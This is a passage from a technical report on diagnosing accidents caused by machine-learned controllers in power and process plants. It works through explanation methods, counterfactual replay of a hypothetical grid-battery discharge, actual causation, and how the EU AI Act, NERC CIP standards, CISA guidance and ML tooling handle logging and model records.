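A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned parameters of image-recognition networks with random numbers. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, still produced almost the same maps. These resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has no learned parameters. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should. In a map made with integrated gradients, a bird remained recognisable, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

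The check is easy to run on a controller, and a method that fails it is useless for diagnosing a particular model version. Passing is weaker evidence that a method is useful. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which adapts the check to time series such as sensor data, cites a later finding that the check's results depend on the data used.

With game-playing agents, the problem was often how researchers interpreted saliency maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that 11 papers had based on these maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested some popular interpretations by changing the games. In Breakout, where a player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a bright patch on the map over a gap in the bricks suggested that the agent had learned to aim for gaps. When they moved the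 gap sideways or mirrored the whole scene, the bright patch did not reliably follow the gap. In another game, Amidar, the map highlighted the displayed score. Altering the score made the agent play worse, by varying amounts, but the map hardly changed. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

Practitioners had no reliable way to choose between explanation methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. After an accident, a vendor and an injured party could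 each pick the method that favoured their case.

Researchers now often check an attribution by changing the inputs it ranks highest and seeing whether the behaviour changes, an approach that *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies such a test to neural networks that plan delivery routes. Changing the highest-ranked location changed the decision in about half the steps. Three attribution methods did almost equally well, and the networks passed a check with random parameters, but the methods highlighted different kinds of input. So explanations that pass the same tests can still give an investigator different leads.

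The tests can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, an explanation of the battery policy's discharge might name only the voltage reading. If an investigator replaces that reading with an ordinary value, the discharge stops, so the explanation gets the best possible score on a test called comprehensiveness. If the investigator instead keeps the reading and replaces everything else, the discharge also stops, because the price is now ordinary, so the explanation gets the worst possible score on another test, sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine which test to use. For preventing another accident, comprehensiveness seems more useful, because it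 shows that correcting the reading would have been enough to prevent the discharge.

### Readable copies of a policy

Engineers can also train a simpler model to imitate the policy and read that model instead. A decision tree is a common choice because it consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a battery is more than 90 percent full. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a tree to imitate a neural network that relieves overloaded lines in a small simulated grid by changing how equipment connects at substations. The tree, which had 100 possible endpoints, chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 percent of test states and one of the network's top three in 99.9 percent.

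The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulations, compared with 37 for the network it imitated. However, the tree relied mainly on how the equipment was connected, while the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded. An investigator who read the tree could therefore predict the network's action correctly but give the wrong reason for it. The agreement figure may also overstate how well the tree matches the network in unusual situations, because two of the 219 possible actions dominated the training examples and a copy can score well by getting those two right.

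In the building study by Butt and colleagues, the neural policy earned a reward of 568, expressed in euros of profit, while a decision tree copying it with at most five levels of questions earned only 29. The tree simplified every action to charge, discharge or idle, and it missed much of the policy's preparation for future prices. It still did better than the existing controller, whose reward was set as zero.

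Before relying on a readable copy, an investigator should check that it reproduces the harmful command and responds as the original does when the suspect input changes. A plant could avoid any mismatch by letting the tree run the equipment, since the tree's rules would then determine each command. The grid result makes this worth trying, but the neural network in that experiment was only partly trained, and in one simulation the tree briefly pushed a line more than 20 percent over its limit.

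### Tracing behaviour to training data or reward

A policy may act badly because its training rewarded the wrong thing. Investigators can often start with the reward formula, which is far shorter than the model. For example, the formula published by Bezold and colleagues subtracts the cost of electricity, a penalty for switching compressors too often, and a penalty for pressure above a reference value, but it has no penalty for pressure below that value. If a controller trained with this formula let the pressure collapse, investigators could reasonably suspect the missing penalty without analyzing the neural network.

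Reward decomposition gives more detail about a single decision. Atrey and colleagues mention it as an alternative to saliency maps. The policy's designers train it to predict each part of the future reward separately, so that the predicted value *Q* of an action *a* is a sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k Q_k(s,a).$$

For the battery, the parts might be income, wear and a penalty for high voltage. Suppose the policy predicted 50 euros of income from discharging, 10 euros of wear and no voltage penalty, against zero for staying idle. The missing penalty would suggest that the voltage reading was wrong. If the policy had instead predicted a penalty of 20 euros and discharged anyway, that would mean the designers had set the penalty too low. An investigator can't easily add this breakdown afterwards, because a policy trained on the total reward doesn't predict the parts.

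Tracing a decision to particular training data is harder. Approximate methods estimate how the model would differ if it had been trained without one example, but only repeated retraining can confirm the estimate. Experiments that remove a whole input during training are also hard to interpret. When Butt and colleagues retrained their policies without humidity readings, one algorithm's reward fell from 568 to 33, while another's rose from 223 to 342. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs. Each retrained policy is also a new policy, so its reward shows whether humidity can be useful, but not whether it influenced a particular decision by the old one.

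### Diagnosing the battery accident

Researchers have rarely tested counterfactual replay on infrastructure. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning had been applied only to simplified environments such as Atari games, but *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) also describes a test on diabetes control. The method in that test searches for a sequence of actions close to the original one that would have led to a better outcome. An investigator could use it to find out what the controller should have done, which is easier to establish than why it did something else.

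For the battery, the investigator has a complete record and a simple model of the feeder, in which the voltage starts at 106 percent, each megawatt raises it by 2.5 points, and the relays trip above 110 percent. Suppose the previous day's version of the controller's model was more cautious and would have ordered only 0.5 megawatts. The investigator changes one element at a time.

| Element changed | Battery output | Voltage | Do the relays trip? |
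|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 MW | 111% | Yes |
| Voltage reading corrected to 106% | 0 | 106% | No |
| Previous model version | 0.5 MW | 107.25% | No |
| Readings over a minute old replaced with a neighbouring meter's | 0 | 106% | No |
| Safety limit of 1.8 MW | 1.8 MW | 110.5% | Yes |
| Safety limit of 1.5 MW | 1.5 MW | 109.75% | No |

Four changes would each have prevented the accident, but some are better remedies than others. The previous model version still discharged into a feeder whose voltage was already high, and avoided the accident only because it discharged less. The investigator should run it again with higher prices before anyone reinstalls it. The limit of 1.5 megawatts leaves a margin of only a quarter of a percentage point, so it would have failed if the voltage had started at 107 percent. Replacing old readings with readings from a neighbouring meter is more robust because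 it also works for other prices and for future meter failures, as long as the neighbouring meter is accurate.

The investigator also has to choose when each replay starts and ends. The rule for old readings would have taken effect at 16:04:10, a minute after the last good measurement, so the replay has to start then and not at the discharge. It should continue for several minutes after the accident because, with the meter still frozen, a cautious policy might increase its output a little later and trip the relays anyway.

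Investigators of the battery accident can change inputs more realistically than many attribution tests do. Blurring part of a game's screen, for example, creates an image the game could never show, and Atrey and colleagues warn that a network's response to such an image may mean little. In the accident, the recorded inputs were already unrealistic because the frozen meter's reading did not match those of neighbouring meters. Correcting that reading makes the inputs consistent again.

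### What "the cause" means when several changes would have helped

The usual test for a cause asks whether the harm would have happened without it. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more precise account, called actual causation, for explaining particular past events. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, give a simplified version. A set of facts *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

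1. *X* = *x* and φ both happened.
2. Changing *X* to some other values *x*′, and leaving everything else as it was, would have prevented φ. In symbols, $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x']\,\neg\varphi$, where *M* is the causal model and *u* the circumstances.
3. No smaller part of *X* meets the second condition.

By this definition, the causes of the battery accident include the false reading, the model version, the rule for missing values, the 2-megawatt limit, the rise in price and the factory's shutdown. If the factory had kept running and the voltage had stayed at 96 percent, full discharge would have raised it only to 101 percent.

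The third condition matters when no single change is enough. Suppose the battery had two voltage meters, both had frozen at 96 percent, and the policy discharged if either showed a low voltage. Correcting only one meter would not have prevented the discharge, so the usual test would count neither reading as a cause. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the two false readings together are a cause. Yaacov and colleagues give each reading a "degree of responsibility", which is one divided by the size of the smallest cause that contains it. Each false reading therefore scores one half, compared with 1 for the safety limit, which alone could have prevented the accident.

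Backup protection creates a different difficulty. If the relays had not disconnected the battery, its own inverter might have done so half a second later, in which case the relays would fail the usual test. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) explains that actual causation can also handle such cases. The full definition allows an investigator to hold other facts as they actually were. The inverter's protection was in fact inactive, and if the investigator holds it that way, the battery would have stayed connected without the relays. The relays therefore count as a cause of the disconnection.

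Researchers have begun to automate the search for causes. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024) used logic-solving software to find causes of safety violations by two learned controllers in simple simulated tasks and by a conventional autopilot in an F-16 simulator. Elimelech and colleagues studied crashes of a simulated car that a neural network steered around obstacles. They looked for a minimal set of obstacles that would reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track. A crash can have more than one such set. Checking every combination of obstacles soon becomes impractical, so they also used an approximate search.

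That method could only remove obstacles or leave them in place. Yaacov and colleagues extended it to move obstacles too, and their version favours small changes that would have prevented the crash. This is closer to what is needed for a plant, where a voltage may be too high or too low but is seldom absent. However, someone has to choose a common scale for comparing different kinds of change. Reducing the battery's limit from 2 to 1.6 megawatts would have been just enough, but whether that is a smaller change than correcting a reading by 10 percentage points depends on the scale.

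The original definition assumes a deterministic system. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends the approach to systems with chance events, and cites Halpern's suggestion to treat the random part as an external circumstance. An investigator can do this for the controller's own random choices if the random seed was recorded, but needs separate records of the weather and customer demand.

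An investigator who writes "the cause" in a report has therefore chosen one of several actual causes. The definition doesn't determine which one to choose, and applying it can't reveal a cause that the investigator left out of the model. For the battery, the best candidate is the rule for missing values, because it replaced the dead meter's missing values with a normal-looking reading and would do so again. The price and the factory's working hours were ordinary events that the controller should have been able to handle.

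### Whether investigators need the model's internal reasons

The battery diagnosis did not explain how the neural network combined 500 numbers into an order to discharge, and people disagree about whether investigators need such an explanation. People who think they don't can point to investigations of human operators. At Texas City, investigators reconstructed what the control-room screen had displayed and what the tower actually contained, without needing to know how the operator's brain worked. Engineers also test valves and sealed electronic parts by their behaviour. Another argument is that a safety layer should stop a dangerous command whatever the reason for it, so its failure is the most important finding. Treating the controller as a black box also has a practical advantage. Elimelech and colleagues note that their analysis does this, whereas a method that has to modify the system's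 software may be impossible to use if the software is proprietary.

The comparison with people is imperfect. Investigators can interview an operator, and they know from experience how tired or distracted people behave. A learned policy may fail in ways no person would. Behavioural tests also cover only the situations someone thinks of trying. If engineers knew which feature of the model produced the bad command, they could look for other situations that would trigger that feature. This would matter most after an accident in which every reading was correct and the command was within its limits. Fixed limits can't catch every harmful command, because the same setpoint may be safe one day and harmful another.

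CISA and its partner agencies list lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and correct, and they encourage operators to explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible. But they write that these tools mainly help AI developers, and that "it is an open question" whether the tools would be adequate for industrial control. They also recommend safe operating limits and a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, neither of which depends on explanation tools being adequate.

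For accidents like the battery's, behavioural tests are enough. They identify the false reading, show which remedies would have worked, and produce results that the other parties can check by running the same replay. Attribution can save time by helping investigators choose which of the 500 inputs to change first, and a wrong choice does little harm if a replay follows. When the inputs were correct and the controller stayed within the limits, there is a much stronger reason to study the model's internals, but the existing tools have not been shown to be reliable enough to explain such an accident without supporting experiments.

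None of the energy and process-control studies described here used explanation tools to investigate a real accident. A controlled trial would be a reasonable substitute. Engineers could hide faults such as a frozen sensor, a wrong limit or corrupted training data in a simulated plant, and ask two groups of investigators to find them. Both groups could use the logs and run replays, but only one would have the explanation tools.

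## Laws, standards and official guidance on AI records

Companies are more likely to keep the records needed for replay when a rule requires it. The European Union's AI Act directly regulates the records of AI systems. In North America, the grid's cybersecurity standards (the CIP standards) cover logs and configurations for any kind of software. CISA and its partner agencies have published voluntary advice on AI in industrial control. A company could follow all of these and still be unable to replay a harmful command, because none of them clearly requires it to keep both the policy's exact inputs and the model that processed them.

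| Instrument | Who has to act | What they record or report | Time limit | Enough for replay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Developers of high-risk AI | Automatic logs of events | Lifetime of the system | Only if the events include every input and someone keeps the model |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Keep those logs | At least six months | As above |
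| AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk AI | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | No, but it restricts changes to the system |
| CIP-007 | Owners of the more important grid control systems | Security events, such as logins | 90 days for the most important | No |
| CIP-010 | The same owners | Approved software versions and changes | Update within 30 days of a change | No, because a list of versions is not a copy |
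| Joint guidance | Nobody (voluntary) | Inputs, outputs, the AI's own identity | None | Nearly, but the model file is missing |

### Which controllers the AI Act covers

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists one high-risk category as AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The category does not include chemical plants, so a machine-learned controller that set the valves of a distillation column in Europe would fall outside it, even if the column were dangerous.

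A grid controller falls within the high-risk category only if it is a safety component. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure can function without. This last condition fits an alarm much better than a controller. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres, whereas the purpose of a policy that decides when a battery should discharge is to make money.

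EU legislators redefined "safety component" in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, the term covers a component that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. It excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience", unless the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

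The vendor of the hypothetical grid battery's control policy could argue that the policy only optimises income. A regulator could answer that a false voltage reading led the policy to push the feeder to 111 percent. The vendor might then point out that the relays disconnected the battery before anyone was hurt. If that argument succeeds, good protective equipment would take a controller out of the law's scope, and there would be no duty to keep logs in case the protection failed. The text supports the regulator somewhat better, because its test is what the AI's failure would endanger and it does not mention backup protection, but a court could disagree.

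The Commission's draft guidelines on classification suggest a restrictive reading of the critical infrastructure category. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the category as a "narrow gateway" with several conditions, all of which a system must meet. The draft guidelines predate the July amendment, so their treatment of controllers may change.

The Omnibus took machinery, including any learned controllers in it, out of the AI Act's main regime. It requires the Commission to add matching rules to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These rules must reflect the AI Act's provisions on logging, developers' retention of logs and incident reports. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, already requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded after a machine's sale, available for five years after each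 upload. The log would help an investigator establish which version was running, but it covers only safety software, and the manufacturer doesn't have to keep copies of the old versions.

### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

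Many controllers will remain exempt from the duties for longer. The Act exempts a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a waterworks controller in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units for years without the logging the Act requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and these may include controllers at some municipal waterworks.

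It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change of design. Under another provision of the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a "substantial modification" if the developer planned and documented them in advance. By analogy, a controller that retrains every night by a fixed procedure could probably keep its exemption, even though none of its original parameters might remain after a year. The Act would then not require a record of the controller's versions, which investigators need most when a controller keeps retraining.

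### What the logs have to contain

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be designed to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, which reproduces the Act's text, lists three purposes the events must be relevant to: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the developer's monitoring of the product after sale, and allowing the user to monitor its operation.

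For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act specifies the minimum contents of the logs, including the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for infrastructure. The developer of the battery policy could define an event as a change of operating mode, an alarm or a command at the safety limit. The log would then contain the full discharge at 16:07:00 but not the 96 percent reading that led to it. Another developer could log all 500 inputs every second. Both could argue that they comply, because the Act requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. The second developer has the better argument, since nobody can trace how a controller functioned without knowing what inputs it received, but an authority would have to insist on that interpretation.

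Engineering advice is more specific than the law. AAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide to complying with the Act, recommends recording input and output data, timestamps and changes made by users. A developer who followed it would have most of what is needed to replay a decision, except the model, its internal memory and its random draws.

Articles 19 and 26 require the developer (the "provider") and the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") each to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is about nine times the 20 days for which PRC-028-1 requires grid recordings to remain retrievable. Investigating slow faults, such as a sensor that drifts over a year, requires logs that go back further, and an authority has grounds to demand longer retention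 because the period must be "appropriate".

If a policy runs on its vendor's servers and the vendor holds the only log, the phrase "under their control" means the plant has no log to keep. The vendor must retain the log, but the missing Tesla snapshot is a good reason for the plant to obtain its own copy.

The Act does more to preserve documents than models. A developer must keep the technical documentation, which describes the system's version and relevant changes over its life, for ten years after the system goes on the market. Regulators can obtain training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. However, the Act doesn't expressly require the developer to keep the parameter file of every version that controlled equipment. Five months after an accident, an investigator might have a complete input log and an accurate description of the version involved, but be unable to run that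 version because its parameter file wasn't kept.

The Omnibus also strengthened a rule that could help when a developer builds a controller around another company's model. The two companies must specify in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will provide so that the developer can meet its obligations. A breach can now lead to a fine. Under this rule, a plant that only uses the controller does not directly get the same rights against the model's supplier.

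### Reporting a serious incident

Under Article 73, the developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the general deadline as 15 days after the developer or user becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's draft guidance. These are upper limits, and a developer must report as soon as it has established a likely link between the AI and the incident.

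Two days is rarely enough to replay a decision, let alone test alternatives, so the Act sensibly allows an incomplete first report. But the word "irreversible" could exclude many blackouts. Power returned to Spain and Portugal within about a day in April 2025, whereas a destroyed transformer can take months to replace. The battery accident would probably not have to be reported unless the high voltage had seriously damaged property or hurt someone.

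Article 73 also requires the developer to tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would stop an engineer from retraining the battery policy with corrected data, finding that the problem had gone away and overwriting the original before the authorities were told.

The restriction has gaps. It requires the developer to inform the authorities, but not to wait for their permission. It applies to the developer's investigations, so it doesn't clearly cover an operator who restarts the controller to get the plant running again. It may not cover scheduled retraining either, because that is hard to describe as an investigation. A policy that is retrained every night could be replaced twice before the two-day deadline expires. An operator who wants to preserve the evidence should suspend automatic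 updates as soon as an incident occurs.

Under Article 73, developers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A utility that developed its own controller might qualify for this exemption, depending on which duties count as equivalent. It could then report a disruption only to its usual regulator, which may not ask about the model.

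*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the Omnibus did postpone the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk until December 2027. Until then, a developer of an infrastructure controller seems unlikely to have an enforceable reporting duty.

### The draft logging standard

Article 12 leaves many details open, so engineers will probably look to technical standards. The international candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft, the last stage before publication, and describes its scope as capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events.

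*Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, nor its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was final. The European draft had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already labels the international text ISO/IEC 24970:2026. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists a publication date of 14 June 2027 for the European edition, less than six months before the duties for infrastructure begin. Developers who wait for that edition will have little time to change their products.

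Such standards are voluntary, but a developer who follows a European standard that the Commission has formally referenced is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The standard's list of events could therefore matter more in practice than the wording of Article 12.

Under its scope, developers are supposed to use ISO/IEC 24970 with a risk management system, which gives some reason for concern about replay. If a developer chooses which events to log by analysing known risks, the log will be weakest for failures that nobody foresaw. For example, a developer who had never considered a frozen voltage meter might see no reason to log the age of each reading. Recording every input avoids this problem.

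### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most useful official text for a plant is voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners. It advises operators to inventory the AI components in their control systems and the equipment that depends on them, and to log the components' inputs and outputs. Operators should configure the logs so that AI decisions can "be tracked for compliance and forensic analysis". In an example about predicting equipment failures, the logs also include timestamps.

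The AI should also have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If a learned policy changed setpoints through an operator's account, the historian would record its commands as the operator's, and an investigator might spend days questioning the operator about a drop in tank level that the policy had caused. A separate identity would also have shown immediately whether the learned controller or Trane's conventional one was running a chiller plant on a given day.

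The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They also prefer designs in which a plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the system has no standing access to the plant's network. They suggest an audited staging buffer for data that goes on to business networks. The buffer could also serve as a record of the policy's inputs if the operator kept its contents and the policy received exactly those values.

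The guidance recommends that contracts with vendors explicitly describe AI features, specify where the models run and let the operator switch the features off. It also recommends that vendors disclose signs that their AI can take inappropriate action. This doesn't cover every new model version, so a vendor that believed its models were safe could replace one without disclosing the change.

An operator who followed the guidance fully could often determine what the controller received and ordered. That would have been enough to find the false voltage in the battery case. Replaying the decision would still require the model file, internal memory, random seed and software environment. The guidance mentions restoring a known good state from backup, but a backup of the current system is a poor substitute for an archive of every version. The agencies also encourage operators to keep updating models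 with new data, which makes the archive more necessary, but they set no retention period.

### Security logs and baselines on the North American grid

NERC's mandatory CIP standards sort control systems into low, medium and high impact by the harm their loss or misuse could do to the grid. A power plant's systems generally reach medium impact at 1,500 megawatts. A 50-megawatt battery would normally be low impact, so CIP-007's logging rule and CIP-010's baseline rule would not apply to it.

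To help detect and investigate cybersecurity incidents, CIP-007 requires owners of medium- and high-impact systems to log security events such as successful logins, failed login attempts and malicious software, as far as the equipment allows. Owners must keep these logs for 90 days for high-impact systems and for medium-impact systems at control centres. For the battery accident, a CIP-007 log could help rule out tampering by showing that nobody had logged in to the controller that afternoon, but it would not contain the voltage reading, the price or the command.

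CIP-010 covers the software itself. For each device or group of devices, the owner documents a baseline configuration with five elements:

1. the operating system or firmware, with its version
2. commercial or open-source application software, with its version
3. custom software
4. network ports that other devices can reach
5. security patches.

The owner must authorise and document any change that departs from the baseline, check beforehand which security controls it could affect, and update the baseline within 30 days. Owners of high-impact systems must also look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. This record would help an investigator because it shows what the company believed was running and who approved it. But it doesn't include a copy of the software, and a policy retrained daily could go through 35 versions between two checks.

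A companion standard, CIP-009, calls for processes to preserve data needed to find the cause of a cybersecurity incident that triggers a recovery plan. This provision usually would not help investigators either, because an ordinary bad decision by a learned policy is not a cybersecurity incident.

The standards are also changing. According to *CMEP Track Day 1* (2026), a presentation by the regional grid reliability body MRO, FERC's final rule on standards for virtual machines dates from March 2026. The revised standards include CIP-007 and CIP-010, so an investigator has to check which version applied on the day of an accident.

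### Whether a supplier can change a model without touching the baseline

*AI Change Management for Utilities*, written by Keirsten Brager for the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier's update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing the CIP-010 baseline, so the utility's change process may miss it. Ampyx sells advice on such matters, but the claim is easy to check against the baseline's five elements.

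| How the model changes | Does a baseline element change? |
|---|---|
| The supplier issues a new software release containing the new model | Yes, the software version |
| The supplier replaces the parameter file and keeps the software version | Not clearly, as parameters are not on the list |
| The supplier replaces a model on its own servers | No, nothing on the utility's equipment changes |
| The policy retrains itself on site | Not clearly, for the same reason as a new parameter file |
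| The new model needs another open network port | Yes, the port |

The argument holds for some updates and fails for others. A utility could reply that a parameter file is custom software, since it determines what the controller does. That reading is reasonable, and a cautious utility should adopt it. But many engineers would call the file data, and the standard does not mention parameter files, so the question remains open.

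The CIP standards cover equipment whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. Unlike a server that hosts an office tool, a supplier's remote server that sends commands to a large power plant every second may meet that definition and need its own baseline. The supplier would then have to treat the server's operating system and software versions as part of a regulated system, but it could still replace the controller's parameters without clearly changing any of the baseline's five elements.

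Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* suggests that when a model version changes, a utility should record the provider, model identifier, version date, release notes, validation results and the decision on whether to roll back. For a controller, the utility should also keep the model file and its hash. If the supplier refuses to provide the file, the contract should at least require advance notice of each new version. Replaying old decisions every night would also reveal many unannounced changes, although a new model might give the same answers as the old one on a small sample.

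### FERC's audit lessons and New York's reports

According to Brager's description of a 13 October 2026 report on CIP audits, FERC staff found growing use of what they call "super intelligence tools" within networks that the CIP standards protect. They gave ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples, and linked their use to CIP-004's rules on who may access systems and information. These are general-purpose assistants, so the finding is evidence that office software is reaching sensitive networks, but it does not show that learned policies were controlling generators.

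The staff report creates no new standard. An earlier edition, FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), notes that the staff's views do not bind the Commission.

Another of the 2026 lessons may matter more for controllers, though FERC staff did not connect it with AI. In two cases, a parent company or contractor ran generation for several registered operators from one control centre. Each operator had rated its systems as low impact, but together they met the medium-impact criteria. If a vendor used a learned policy to run forty 50-megawatt batteries from one centre, it would control 2,000 megawatts. If each battery's owner assessed only its own site, perhaps nobody would apply the logging and baseline rules to the centre, even though a bad model update could affect all forty batteries at once.

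In September 2026, New York ordered utilities to report on their use of AI every six months. An investigator could learn from these reports which utilities had a learned controller and whom to ask about it. But the reports would be too infrequent to identify which version of the controller issued a particular command, since a controller that retrains daily goes through about 180 versions between reports.

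## What machine-learning deployment tools record, compared with what investigators need

An operator who wants better records than the rules require will probably start with the tools that machine-learning engineers already use. Most of these tools were developed to compare training runs and keep online services running. As a result, an investigator will usually find good records of how engineers built a model but poor records of what it did at a particular time.

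### What each tool keeps

MLflow, an open-source toolkit, and Weights & Biases (W&B), a commercial product, are experiment trackers. They record the settings and results of each run, which is one attempt to train a model. MLflow also includes a model registry, which stores models under version numbers. Four other kinds of tool may hold part of the evidence.

| Tool | What it keeps in ordinary use | What someone has to add or switch on |
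|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | Settings and results of training runs | Automatic logging in MLflow; examples of the data |
| Model registry | Registered versions, each with a link to its training run | A log of which version was in control, and when |
| Data versioning | A hash and a copy of each file an engineer adds | A second copy on shared storage |
| Feature store | Prepared inputs for training and live use | A log of the values the model received |
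| Serving log | Response times and errors | Inputs and outputs |
| Drift monitor | Summary statistics of inputs and outputs | The values behind the statistics |

One line of code turns on MLflow's automatic logging. According to MLflow, the tool then saves the training settings, performance figures, model files, a description of the dataset, software versions and the Git commit, a code that identifies the exact version of the program in Git, the usual system for tracking changes to software. Some platforms turn the logging on by default. Microsoft does this in its notebooks (documents in which engineers write and run code step by step), where the default settings save models and datasets but not examples of the inputs.

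Databricks automatically logs training in interactive notebooks, but it doesn't automatically log runs that a program starts with MLflow's start command unless someone adds a line of code to turn this on. A controller that retrains every night almost certainly does so from a scheduled program, so a team could have full records of its early experiments but sparse records of the models that later ran the plant.

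By default, W&B logs code and the computer's workload but not examples from the dataset. Its help pages conflict on whether it also logs the Git commit by default. According to *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?*, W&B collects the commit automatically, but another page lists it among the items that require a setting called Code Saving. The first page is probably right, because W&B also explains how to turn the collection off. An operator can check by looking at one recent run.

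DVC (Data Version Control), an open-source tool, extends Git to large data files. It computes a hash of each file that an engineer adds and writes the hash into a small text file, which the engineer stores in Git with the code. The data go into a separate folder on the engineer's computer, and another command copies them to shared storage. If the computer fails before anyone runs that command, the data are lost, although the hash remains in Git.

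A feature store supplies a model with prepared inputs, such as the average voltage over the past ten minutes. It usually has an offline part, which holds a history for training, and a fast online part for live use. In Feast, a widely used open-source feature store, the online part holds only the latest value of each input, so an investigator would have to look up the value at 16:07:00 in the offline part. That value may include a reading that the meter took at 16:06:50 but which arrived at 16:10, too late for the policy to have used it.

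Serving logs come closest to what an investigator needs. Amazon's SageMaker, a cloud service for running models, can save a model's inputs and outputs, but engineers have to turn this on and choose what percentage of requests to save. If they save 10 percent, the log has a one-in-ten chance of containing the battery's harmful decision at 16:07:00. It would also contain about 23 of the 230 earlier cycles in which the policy received the frozen voltage. Those might be enough to reveal the fault, but not to replay the discharge.

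An experiment tracker is a poor substitute for a serving log. Weights & Biases, for example, writes only to the current and next steps of a run's history, so if a value reaches the logger several cycles late, the tool can't record it in the correct step.

### From one command back to the training data

Suppose the investigator of the battery accident has only these tools. The historian shows an order for 2 megawatts at 16:07:00, and the investigator tries to trace that order to the data that shaped the policy.

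Investigators may get stuck at the first step, establishing what the policy's inputs were. Without a serving log, the best remaining source is the drift monitor, which compares recent inputs with those from training. It would probably show nothing unusual. The preprocessing had filled the gap with the last good reading, so the monitor would count no missing values in the policy's inputs, and 96 percent is an ordinary voltage. A monitor on the meter's raw data would find 230 missing values out of the day's 86,400, or 0.27 percent, which may be too few to raise an alarm.

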